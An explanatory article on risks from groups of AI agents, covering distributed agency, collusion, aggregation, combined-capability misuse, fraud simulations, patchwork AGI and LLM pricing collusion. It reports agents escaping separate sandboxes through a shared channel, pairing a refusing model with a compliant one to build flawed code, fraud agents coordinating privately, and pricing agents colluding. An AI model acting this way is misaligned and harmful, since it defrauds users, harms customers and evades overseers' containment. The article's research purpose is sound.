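# Threats from groups of AI agents in which no single agent is in control

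## What changes when a threat comes from many AI agents

Multi-agent risk is the part of AI safety that deals with harms several AI systems cause together. Such harms can occur even when no single system planned them, carried them out alone or could have stopped them. Most accounts of danger from AI instead focus on one model that pursues the wrong goals or one person who misuses a model. Automated sellers, for instance, might settle on high prices without exchanging messages, or many AI assistants might empty a bank because each withdraws its own customer's savings to protect them. Research on these risks draws on game theory, economics, computer security and the science of complex systems.

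### Agents, instances and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists the components around the model: perception modules that take in text, images and the output of tools, action modules that operate software or machinery, and a memory that carries over from one interaction to the next. The difference from a chatbot matters for safety because actions are hard to undo. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it is too late to prevent the harm once an agent has deleted a file or sent a payment.

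An instance is one running copy of a model. Copying software costs little, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the high cost of training over millions of instances. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematics problem about the motion of fluids, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages while solving it, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

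An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Those 10,000 agents had one principal, but ten shopping assistants competing for the same concert tickets probably have ten, and those principals want incompatible things.

A threat model describes where a harm comes from, what steps lead to it and where someone could stop it. Engineers use threat models to decide which defences to build, so a source of harm missing from the model tends to get no defence.

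### The single-actor picture

In a single-actor threat, one agent or person intends, performs or controls the harmful outcome. Google DeepMind's published safety plan shows how much of the field's effort goes to threats of this kind. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), identifies four areas of risk. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that a system causes without knowing it. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour or to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented them.

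Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, where there is an adversary to defend against. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own approach, and often new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply. That is reasonable for a developer's technical plan, and they expect much of their technical work to help with structural risks anyway. The wider literature has the same focus, though. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that researchers developed most safety and alignment methods, from training on human feedback to monitoring a model's written reasoning, with a single powerful entity in mind.

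Six assumptions come with the single-actor picture, and a group of agents can break each of them.

| Assumption | What a defender does with it | How several agents can break it |
|---|---|---|
| One set of goals to align | Train the model to serve its principal's aims | Agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still work against one another |
| One system to test | Examine the model before release | Some behaviour appears only when agents interact, and a test of each agent alone misses it |
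| One boundary to contain | Run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment | Agents in separate sandboxes can meet in any place that all of them can read and write |
| One intent to detect | Look for a harmful plan in the agent's reasoning or messages | Each agent may hold a harmless-looking part of the plan, or there may be no plan |
| One thing to switch off | Stop the agent | Other agents can carry on the work, perhaps on another company's machines |
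| One party to hold responsible | Trace the harm to whoever built, ran or misused the agent | Many parties contribute a little each, and perhaps none of them foresaw the result |

The evidence for these breakages is uneven. For goals, there is at least one direct comparison, cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Researchers compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which the developer Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Because the models had this training in both arrangements, the arrangement is the most likely source of the difference.

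The same paper also cites a finding that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter what the group decides, even with identical models and prompts. Testing those agents one at a time would not have revealed this effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, adds that the reasoning behind a group's decision is scattered across many agents and handoffs, with no single record of the whole. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the more general claim that a system made up entirely of compliant components may still behave unsafely.

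Containment has already failed in practice: in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For intent, the clearest case is an invented one. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents inside companies, a support agent and a retention agent each issue a payment that the rules permit, and the two payments together exceed the company's cap. A monitor that read both agents' reasoning would find no harmful plan, because there is none. (A shared running total would solve this particular problem, which is some comfort.)

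The assumption about switching off is sounder than the others, at least where one developer runs all the agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such a switch would work well for 10,000 instances in one company's data centre, but poorly for a market whose agents come from several developers and in some cases run on users' own computers. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands" in assigning responsibility within large multi-agent systems. When no person or body meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

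### A test for distributed agency

Agency is distributed when several agents produce an outcome that none of them controls. Many such cases can be identified by checking whether the outcome would still have occurred no matter which single participant, human or AI, had been removed or corrected. Shah and colleagues define structural risks in nearly the same way.

If a person commands a thousand copies of a model to break into a company's servers, deleting one copy leaves 999 running, but stopping the person before they give the order prevents the attack. This is a single-actor threat, however many copies are involved, because one person's intention directs the whole operation. That would change if the copies kept going after the person lost interest or access. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI staff directed agents in a similar way for a benign purpose. They chose the problems, gave different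 versions of them to different groups of agents, moved agents between problems and passed useful findings between groups.

A group with a replaceable leader is harder to classify. Suppose one agent assigns tasks for the others to carry out, and another agent takes over if that leader stops. At any moment one agent is in charge, and a monitor that examined it would find a plan. But removing the leader only delays the group briefly, so by the test the agency is distributed.

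That verdict depends on what counts as one agent. If every possible leader is an instance of the same model, with the same flaw, then a single correction to the model rules them all out as leaders. The threat is spread across many instances but has a single source, the model. In Shah and colleagues' phrase "one system's alignment", the "system" could be either an instance or the model. Tomašev and colleagues list descent from a single base model among the advantages that AI groups have over human ones, since copies are less likely to be at odds with one another, so I would not expect this difficulty to be rare.

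The test gives a clearer result in a market with no leader. Hammond and colleagues mention that AI assistants that constantly search for better products and switch their users to them could set off a run on bank deposits. Each assistant moves its user's savings when another bank looks better or safer. The withdrawals weaken the first bank, which gives the remaining assistants more reason to move their users' savings too. Removing any one assistant does not stop the run, and correcting one so that it stays put only makes its user the last to withdraw. The assistants need not share a model, a developer or a plan. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its parts.

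The removal test can also miss distributed agency, as the two payments show. If the cap is $100 and each agent pays out $60, removing either agent brings the total down to $60. By this test, one agent could have prevented the harm, although neither controlled the total or knew about it. If a third agent also pays $60, the total is $180 and removing any one agent leaves $120. The harm now counts as distributed, although what the original two agents did and knew hasn't changed. The removal test is therefore not enough when every contribution is necessary, and an investigator also has to check whether any agent intended or steered the result.

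### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable and by how far the agents' objectives agree. They wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. Two self-driving cars that are both trying to avoid a crash can still collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers who should compete keep prices high together. Hammond and colleagues set aside cases of pure opposition, in which one side can gain only what another loses, because cooperation could not benefit both sides.

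Their definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It includes any outcome among agents with mixed motives that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. (Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.) Examples include wars and the overfishing of a lake.

One low-stakes example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Imagine 100 tables and 100 parties of diners. If each party books one table, everybody eats. If the quickest assistants book ten tables each, ten parties hold every table and the other 90 wait for cancellations. Some cancellations come too late, so tables stand empty while people go without dinner, even though every assistant has served its user well. If one assistant holds back and books a single table, the next assistant in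 the queue takes the other nine. A booking fee would probably end the problem by changing the rules rather than the agents.

Experiments with language models have produced conflict too. In a 2024 experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues gave agents shared resources to manage, such as a fishing lake. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent started taking too much, others often responded by taking more. In another 2024 experiment, by Rivera and colleagues, agents played the governments of eight countries, and all five models tested escalated in some form even when they had peaceful options. The models in both experiments are long out of date, so the numbers can't be used to predict how agents behave in 2026.

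Better models will not necessarily remove the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing an objective that clashes with the common good. They also think AI systems could help by searching through more possible settlements than human negotiators can, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. How much that helps depends on the principals, because agents loyal to bitterly opposed principals will have opposing goals too.

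### Seven risk factors, and what the taxonomy leaves out

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to failure more or less regardless of what the agents want:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can sink a bargain or reward deception.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
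- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops or become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, while agents that can may also make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can acquire goals or abilities that none of its members has.
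- Multi-agent security: many agents together open up new methods of attack and new targets.

The report includes a case study for each of these factors except emergent agency, and Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative.

The taxonomy defines its three failure modes by incentives, not by who is in control. A person could order a thousand pricing agents to keep prices up, or rival firms' agents could arrive at the same prices without such an order. Both count as collusion, and only the removal test distinguishes them. Bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent has no failure mode of its own. The taxonomy lists it under network effects, one of the risk factors, along with many agents failing at once because they share a flaw. Incompetence also appears only under the risk factors.

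Hammond and colleagues deliberately omit other topics. They exclude any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, so they don't cover the alignment of a single model, and they say almost nothing about the benefits of multi-agent systems. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar distinction, attributing scheming and sycophancy to the single agent and its tools, and cascades and polarisation to interaction. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) overlaps heavily with the Hammond taxonomy but gives more attention to the consequences for the larger systems in which the agents work.

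Some experts doubt that multi-agent risk is a separate kind of risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one respondent suspected that it is one way humans could lose control of AI, as they lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another comment in the study was that proper controls on deployed AI systems can deal with cyberattacks by coordinated agents. That is plausible for an attack by copies of one model, which a single developer can correct, but much less plausible for the run on the bank, where every assistant is already working as its developer intended.

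## How agents can do together what none does alone

In a bank run, every withdrawal is legal and most are sensible, but together they can make the bank fail. Actions that are each acceptable can cause harm together in at least three ways. Their effects may add up to too much, each agent may see too little of the task to recognise the danger, or the group may have an ability that no single agent has.

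### Aggregation

In aggregation, each agent's contribution stays under a limit but the total exceeds it. Suppose a clinic's booking site can answer 200 requests a second and allows each visitor one request a second. If 300 assistants each check for a free appointment once a second, the site goes down even though they all obey the rule. Tomašev and colleagues describe a slower version, in which agents fill a shared database with redundant summaries. One extra summary does no harm, but thousands make the database less accurate and harder to search.

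The clinic's rule limits how often each visitor can make requests, but the site can only handle a certain total. A rule-maker who expected 300 assistants could allow each of them two requests every three seconds, and the site would just cope. A 301st assistant would overload it, and copying an assistant takes almost no effort.

Small chances add up too. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful on a given day. With 1,000 such agents acting independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. (Each accident would still be one agent's doing, so this is a larger amount of ordinary risk and not distributed agency.)

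### Divided knowledge

Sometimes each agent sees only a harmless part of what the group is doing, and none sees that the parts are harmful in combination. For example, a patient's heart clinic and dentist might both use prescribing agents that can't read each other's records. Each agent might prescribe a drug that is safe by itself but dangerous when taken with the other. Either agent would have refused if it had seen the other prescription.

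A person can also deliberately divide a harmful task among agents so that none of them sees what it is for. This is a single-actor threat because the person knows the purpose. In the case of the prescribing agents, no one divided the work to cause harm.

Ordinary software already divides knowledge in this way. In coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a main agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, often one that runs on a cheaper model, and then work from the sub-agent's report. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested how this affects reliability by planting forged documents in a store of fictional records and asking questions about the contents. In one set of 180 trials in Claude Code, the main agent, Claude Opus 5, searched the store itself. It detected every time that the forgery lacked the usual mark of origin, and it accepted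 the false claim once. When it had to rely on reports from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, those reports mentioned the missing mark in only 96 of 180 trials, and the main agent gave the false answer 75 times.

This example only partly shows agents doing together what none does alone. Haiku got 136 of the 180 questions wrong when it worked alone, so a test of each agent would have given some warning. Handing the task to another copy of Opus 5 produced no errors in 180 trials. But Opus was also partly at fault, because it accepted the forgery in 21 of the 96 trials where Haiku's report mentioned the problem. The effect also depends on the forgery. Some forgeries fooled the strong model even when it read them itself, so delegation could add few errors.

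### Combined capability

Agents with different strengths can do together what none of them can do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured this with models that are now long out of date. They paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker one that mostly complied, to produce working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded in 43% of cases, with Claude 3 Opus doing only harmless work.

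Splitting the task and giving all the pieces to Llama raised its success rate only to 3%, so the gain came from combining models. Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, rose from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

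Here too a person sets the goal, so a single actor is behind the threat. The experiment matters for distributed agency because agents with the same complementary strengths could combine them without anyone arranging it, for instance in a market where agents buy services from one another.

### Why safety does not carry over from parts to whole

The general point is that "each agent passes test T" does not imply "the group passes T". In symbols, for agents $a_1$ to $a_n$:

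$$T(a_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(a_n) \not\Rightarrow T(\{a_1, \dots, a_n\})$$

The total harm from a group of $n$ agents is $H = h_1 + \dots + h_n + I$, where $h_i$ is the harm agent $i$ would do alone and $I$ is the harm added by their interaction. If $L$ is the most harm that is tolerable, the group is safe if the agents' effects are independent, so that $I$ is zero, and the individual harms add up to no more than $L$. Testing agents one at a time can ensure the second condition, provided that each agent must do no more than $L/n$ harm to pass and $n$ does not grow, but it does not measure $I$.

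Aggregation can push the total over the limit even when the interaction term $I$ is zero. Divided knowledge and combined capability cause harm through $I$, which can be large even when every $h_i$ is zero. The interaction can also reduce harm. For example, a pharmacy agent that saw both prescriptions would make the prescribing agents safer than they are separately.

Other software can fail in the same way. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites software engineering research going back to 1995 on components that work correctly alone but conflict when combined. *AgentRFC* (2026) applies the idea to protocols, the rules by which agents call tools and delegate work. If a bridge passes unchecked outputs from one protocol to another that bases delegation decisions on them, the combination can have a security flaw that analyzing either protocol alone would miss.

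*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves formally that agents can reach a forbidden capability together when none can reach it alone. Its counterexample has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and the forbidden $f$, and a single rule that whoever has both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can get $f$. One agent holds $u_1$ and another holds $u_2$, so neither can reach $f$ alone, but together they can. This could not happen if every rule had only one precondition, because any capability the group could reach would then be within reach of some member alone.

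Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools, taken from two public collections, and found rules with several preconditions in 42.6% of them. Most such rules are harmless (an itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel), so the figure does not measure how often they are dangerous.

A further theorem shows that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimally unsafe set, meaning one that leads to something forbidden but would stop doing so if any one capability were missing. Testing agents in pairs is therefore not enough either. If a forbidden ability needs three capabilities and three agents each have a different one, every pair passes, but the three together are unsafe. Spera also proves that checking whether a set is minimally unsafe belongs to a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the system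 grows.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old, since security researchers have studied for decades how separate permissions can combine into access that nobody meant to grant. The model contains no quantities, so it can't represent aggregation. It also treats capabilities as pooled whether or not the agents would ever share them, so it shows what a group could do but not how likely that is. Finding out how groups actually behave takes experiments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that group failures often need many rounds of interaction to develop, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them.

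### Groups of agents told to commit fraud

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of language-model agents, with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and they started from a pool of scam posts. The full set of posts covered 28 kinds of fraud, such as false investments and bogus charities. The researchers tried 16 models as fraudsters, and in most experiments the ordinary users ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model.

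Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 took money from 41% of the users, far more than those running on any other model. Those running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded only 17% of users, even though they succeeded in more of their private chats (64%, against 60.2% for DeepSeek-R1). Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to what the DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters did in public, where they amplified scams and used accomplices to make them more visible.

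The most informative comparison is between runs with and without the fraudsters' private channel, with everything else unchanged. Without the channel, the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-R1 fell from 41% to 17%, and the success rate in private chats fell from 60.2% to 35%. Both arms had ten fraudsters, so the comparison measures the effect of coordination, not group size. Results for another model, DeepSeek-V3, ranged from 11% to 18% across the study's baseline runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but a drop of 24 points is probably real.

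*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, argues that threats from groups are fundamentally different from a simple sum of individual risks. The fraud experiments support that only in part. With DeepSeek-V3, 10 fraudsters among 100 users defrauded 18 of them, and 100 fraudsters among 1,000 users defrauded 165, close to the 180 that a simple sum would give. With DeepSeek-R1, however, the private channel more than doubled the number of victims while the number of fraudsters stayed the same.

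An earlier study from the same research group, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), did compare a lone agent with a group. It simulated dishonest selling in an online shop and the spread of false news, usually with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. Most of the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times. In the false-news simulation, they varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100 while holding their total activity constant. A single, very active agent reduced the spread of misinformation. More than ten agents increased it significantly, though each extra agent eventually added less. The researchers suspect that the lone agent kept pushing its preferred content through the recommendation system and neglected the rest.

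The researchers also compared groups with and without a leader. In the centralised version, a leader chose tasks and broadcast them. In the decentralised version, each agent could recognise its accomplices' posts and decided for itself whether to support them. The leaderless groups got more likes and reposts for false news, and more sales and profit in the shop. The researchers' explanation is that followers of one leader end up behaving alike, while independent agents explore more. Another possible explanation is that a small model makes a poor leader. In the fraud study, DeepSeek-R1 was the most harmful model, and in at least one recorded case a DeepSeek-R1 agent took the lead and gave its accomplices roles to play. I would therefore not conclude that leaderless groups are generally more harmful.

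In both studies, the researchers prompted the malicious agents to do harm. In the social-network simulations, the prompts also told each agent that it belonged to a malicious group and reported the group's progress. The results therefore show what agents can do with a harmful goal, but they are not evidence that agents would adopt one (the next section covers agents that collude without instruction). The agents worked out for themselves how to cooperate. In the fraud study, Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but the other models rarely refused.

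Some of the agents in these cases are also unsafe on their own. A fraudster that asks strangers for money fails an individual test, and the defences that worked best against DeepSeek-V3 took advantage of this. A monitor that banned suspicious accounts cut the share of users defrauded from 15% to 3%, and encouraging every ordinary user to share warnings cut it to 2%. Warning labels on posts and chats only cut it to 10%. When the surviving fraudsters could study what their banned accomplices had posted, the monitor's detection rate fell from about 90% to about 75%. In another test, the share defrauded fell from 11% to 1% when the ordinary users ran on DeepSeek-V3 instead of Qwen-2.5-32B, and nobody knows how human users would compare.

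### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

People usually build groups of AI agents to combine their capabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task that people can routinely perform. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents rather than as a single system. No agent in the network would be general, but together their skills and tools would cover the full range of tasks.

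One example is a group of agents producing a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyze the trends, and then it writes the summary. No member of the group could have produced the report alone. If a network could do this for enough kinds of work, it would have general capabilities that none of its agents had individually. The worry is that no developer would have tested the network as a whole, and perhaps nobody would notice when it became general.

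The argument for expecting agents to combine their abilities in this way is mainly economic. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and specialised agents may stay slightly cheaper even if prices fall. That creates demand for software that sends each task to a suitable agent, and common protocols make it easier for agents to find and use one another. A better coordinator could suddenly make the network much more capable, though the network might not need one if agents can buy missing skills from one another. People could also fill some of the gaps, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a weaker form of patchwork AGI so long as the network set the objectives. The idea has a precedent in Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, in which very advanced abilities come from many limited services working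 together.

The hypothesis would gain support if networks routinely solved problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide range of fields. Tomašev and colleagues would also look for new collaborations that produce new kinds of ability, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They expect high deployment costs to delay the process. If a single model became general first, the hypothesis would be wrong about the order, but a network of such models would still need oversight.

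The evidence from 2026 is mixed. One of the paper's premises is out of date. It put most models' limit on software tasks at under three hours of human work, but leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes the single-system route more plausible than it was. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents show how much a group can achieve, but they were an organised team working in one field, so they provide little evidence on whether generality could arise unplanned in a market. The agents in the July 2026 incident also divided work among themselves, but they too belonged to one company's fleet.

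Wang and Mannby provide better evidence for the economic half of the argument, since both products they tested hand work to cheaper models by default. In Codex, however, the main agent fell for one type of forgery in none of 180 trials when it read the records itself and in 44 when it delegated, much closer to the weaker model's own 58. A patchwork assembled to save money could attempt a wide range of tasks and still be no more dependable than its cheapest members. For now, the case for taking the hypothesis seriously rests more on economics than on anything observed. The safeguards its supporters propose, mostly rules for markets of agents, do not depend on the hypothesis being true.

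### Could one strong agent do the same?

A sceptic can object that one sufficiently capable agent could play every part in turn, so groups matter only while individual agents are weak, and the sensible policy is to control the strongest agent. The objection has some merit. Jones and colleagues point out that when all the models in a combination are copies of one model, the problem they study reduces to the misuse of a single model. In the false-news experiment, the lone agent may have done badly because it had only one account, and an agent with a hundred accounts might have matched the group.

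A group can pool time and money as well as skill. Ten thousand agents can do as much work in a day as one agent of the same speed does in 27 years, if the work can be split into pieces that are done at the same time. People have much longer to notice an attack that takes 27 years than one that takes a day. Ten agents that are each allowed to spend $100 can together buy something for $1,000, which none of them could do alone, however intelligent it was.

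Access rights are the hardest to replace with skill. Suppose a company requires approval from two departments before it sends a large payment. An agent with one department's credentials cannot give both approvals, however capable it is, but two agents with one approval each can send the payment using only the rights they already have. Spera's three-capability example works the same way. A single agent could try to steal the second credential or talk someone into handing it over, but that would break a rule, and a monitor could detect it.

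The objection therefore holds for copies of one model that share a principal, a budget and a set of permissions, because such a group is close to being a single agent that can do many things at once. As models improve, groups that depend on complementary skills should also matter less, because a single model will have all the skills. Groups whose members hold different permissions for different principals will still matter, and a developer that has made its own model safe cannot control what the other members can contribute.

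## Collusion between AI agents

The fraudsters in the social-network simulations worked together because their prompts made them members of a malicious group. Agents can also come to cooperate against someone when nobody has asked them to, and in the case economists have studied most, they do so without exchanging messages.

Collusion between agents can harm third parties or the agents' own principals. When the pricing agents of two rival shops keep prices high, the shops profit at their customers' expense. When two agents working for the same company secretly reserve the easy jobs for each other, the company loses. The company has good reason to read its agents' messages and stop the collusion, but a shop has little reason to investigate an agent that has found a way to charge more.

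Explicit collusion relies on an agreement or messages, such as two agents emailing each other a minimum price. Tacit collusion needs neither, because each agent responds to what the others do. For example, one petrol station raises its price on Monday, the station across the road follows on Tuesday, and neither undercuts the other because each expects retaliation.

### When tacit collusion pays

Tacit collusion looks unstable, since either seller could win the other's customers by charging slightly less. It can last only if the sellers compete repeatedly, so that undercutting today means lower profits later. Economists call this a repeated game.

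Suppose two online shops sell the same phone charger and reset their prices once a week. Each earns a weekly profit of $C$ while both keep prices high. A shop that cheats by undercutting earns $D$ for one week, after which collusion breaks down for good and each shop earns only $N$. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to the shop today. Colluding for ever is then worth

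$$C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots = \frac{C}{1-\delta}$$

and cheating now is worth

$$D + \delta N + \delta^2 N + \dots = D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}$$

Colluding pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $C \ge (1-\delta)D + \delta N$, which rearranges to

$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N}$$

With $C = 50$, $D = 100$ and $N = 20$, the threshold is $50/80 = 0.625$. A shop that values next week's dollar at 90 cents gets $500 from colluding and $280 from cheating, so it keeps its price up. If it values that dollar at only 50 cents, it gets $100 from colluding and $120 from cheating, so it undercuts.

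Fast software makes the condition easier to meet because a cheat profits only until the rival reacts. Imagine that the shops value a dollar in a year's time at 60 cents, perhaps because the charger may be obsolete by then. If they reviewed prices once a year, the discount factor would be 0.6 and cheating would pay. If they review prices every month, the discount factor for one month is $0.6^{1/12}$, or about 0.96, and collusion is stable. (The profits $C$, $D$ and $N$ all shrink to a twelfth, so the threshold stays where it was.)

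Transparency helps too, since a shop can't punish a price cut that it doesn't see. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that notices cheating only with probability $\rho$:

$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho(C-N)}$$

When $\rho$ is 1, this is the original condition. The threshold in the example rises from 0.625 to 0.77 when the rival notices half the time, and to 0.89 when it notices one time in five.

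Similar software makes collusion easier because every seller has to meet the condition, and one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion. Shops that run the same model with the same instructions are probably about equally patient, and each is more likely to understand the other's price rise as an invitation to raise its own. Extra sellers make collusion harder. If five shops shared the same total profits, $C$ would be 20 and $N$ would be 8, while a shop that cheated could still take 100, so the threshold would rise to 0.87.

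*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues on similar grounds that letting AI set prices changes the nature of markets, because AI agents can process a full price history in milliseconds and carry out punishments without anger or forgiveness. But the condition shows only that collusion can last once it exists. Many other outcomes can also last in a repeated game, including ordinary competition, and experiments are needed to find out which ones real agents reach.

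### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

The first well-known experiments used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs eventually learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to. They also learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own that shrank over several periods, much as the theory suggests. Sceptics replied that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them, so real firms might never use them.

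Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, and found that pricing algorithms increased margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This is what one would expect if the algorithms had softened competition, since an algorithm that merely predicted demand better should have helped a station whatever its neighbours used. The result does not show how the algorithms might have done so.

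### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models can set prices without special training, which removes the sceptics' main objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a machine. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars.

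If each unit costs $1 to make, ordinary competition in this market leads to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. The agents consistently ended up above the competitive price, but how far above depended on a few words in the prompt. Pairs earned close to the monopoly profit when the prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. With the other version, which mentioned that a seller with the lower price usually sells more, they still charged an average of $1.69.

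Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason. The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding price wars, so the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The effects are small, and the researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes, but the fact that the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions suggests that their content caused the changes.

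The agents' punishments were far milder than the permanent price war in the model. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first prompt cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period, and an agent with the second prompt cut its price by less. An added instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones should also have weakened collusion, but the average price hardly changed. So the agents probably weren't calculating whether cheating would be profitable. A general reluctance to start price wars, learned in training, would explain these results at least as well, and it would also raise prices.

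The behaviour has persisted in models newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose less, to just under halfway between their competitive and monopoly levels. In related work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

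Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them, so that each faces less competition for the products it concentrates on. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents did this in a market with several products, where firms choose how much of each to make and the total supply determines the price. Fish and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt also mattered in auctions. Two bidders whose prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders whose prompt pointed out that higher bids win more often.

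All these experiments limited or prevented communication between the agents. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, published a test in which the agents could communicate. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its competitors. This explicit collusion by a then-frontier model suggests that tests without a message channel may understate the problem.

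### Does it survive in realistic markets?

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion persists when sellers differ in their software, data and patience, as real sellers do. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, in a market with the same competitive and monopoly prices as the one above. "Patient" agents were instructed to value future profits, and "short-sighted" ones cared only about the current period. Each row of the table summarises ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

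| Sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
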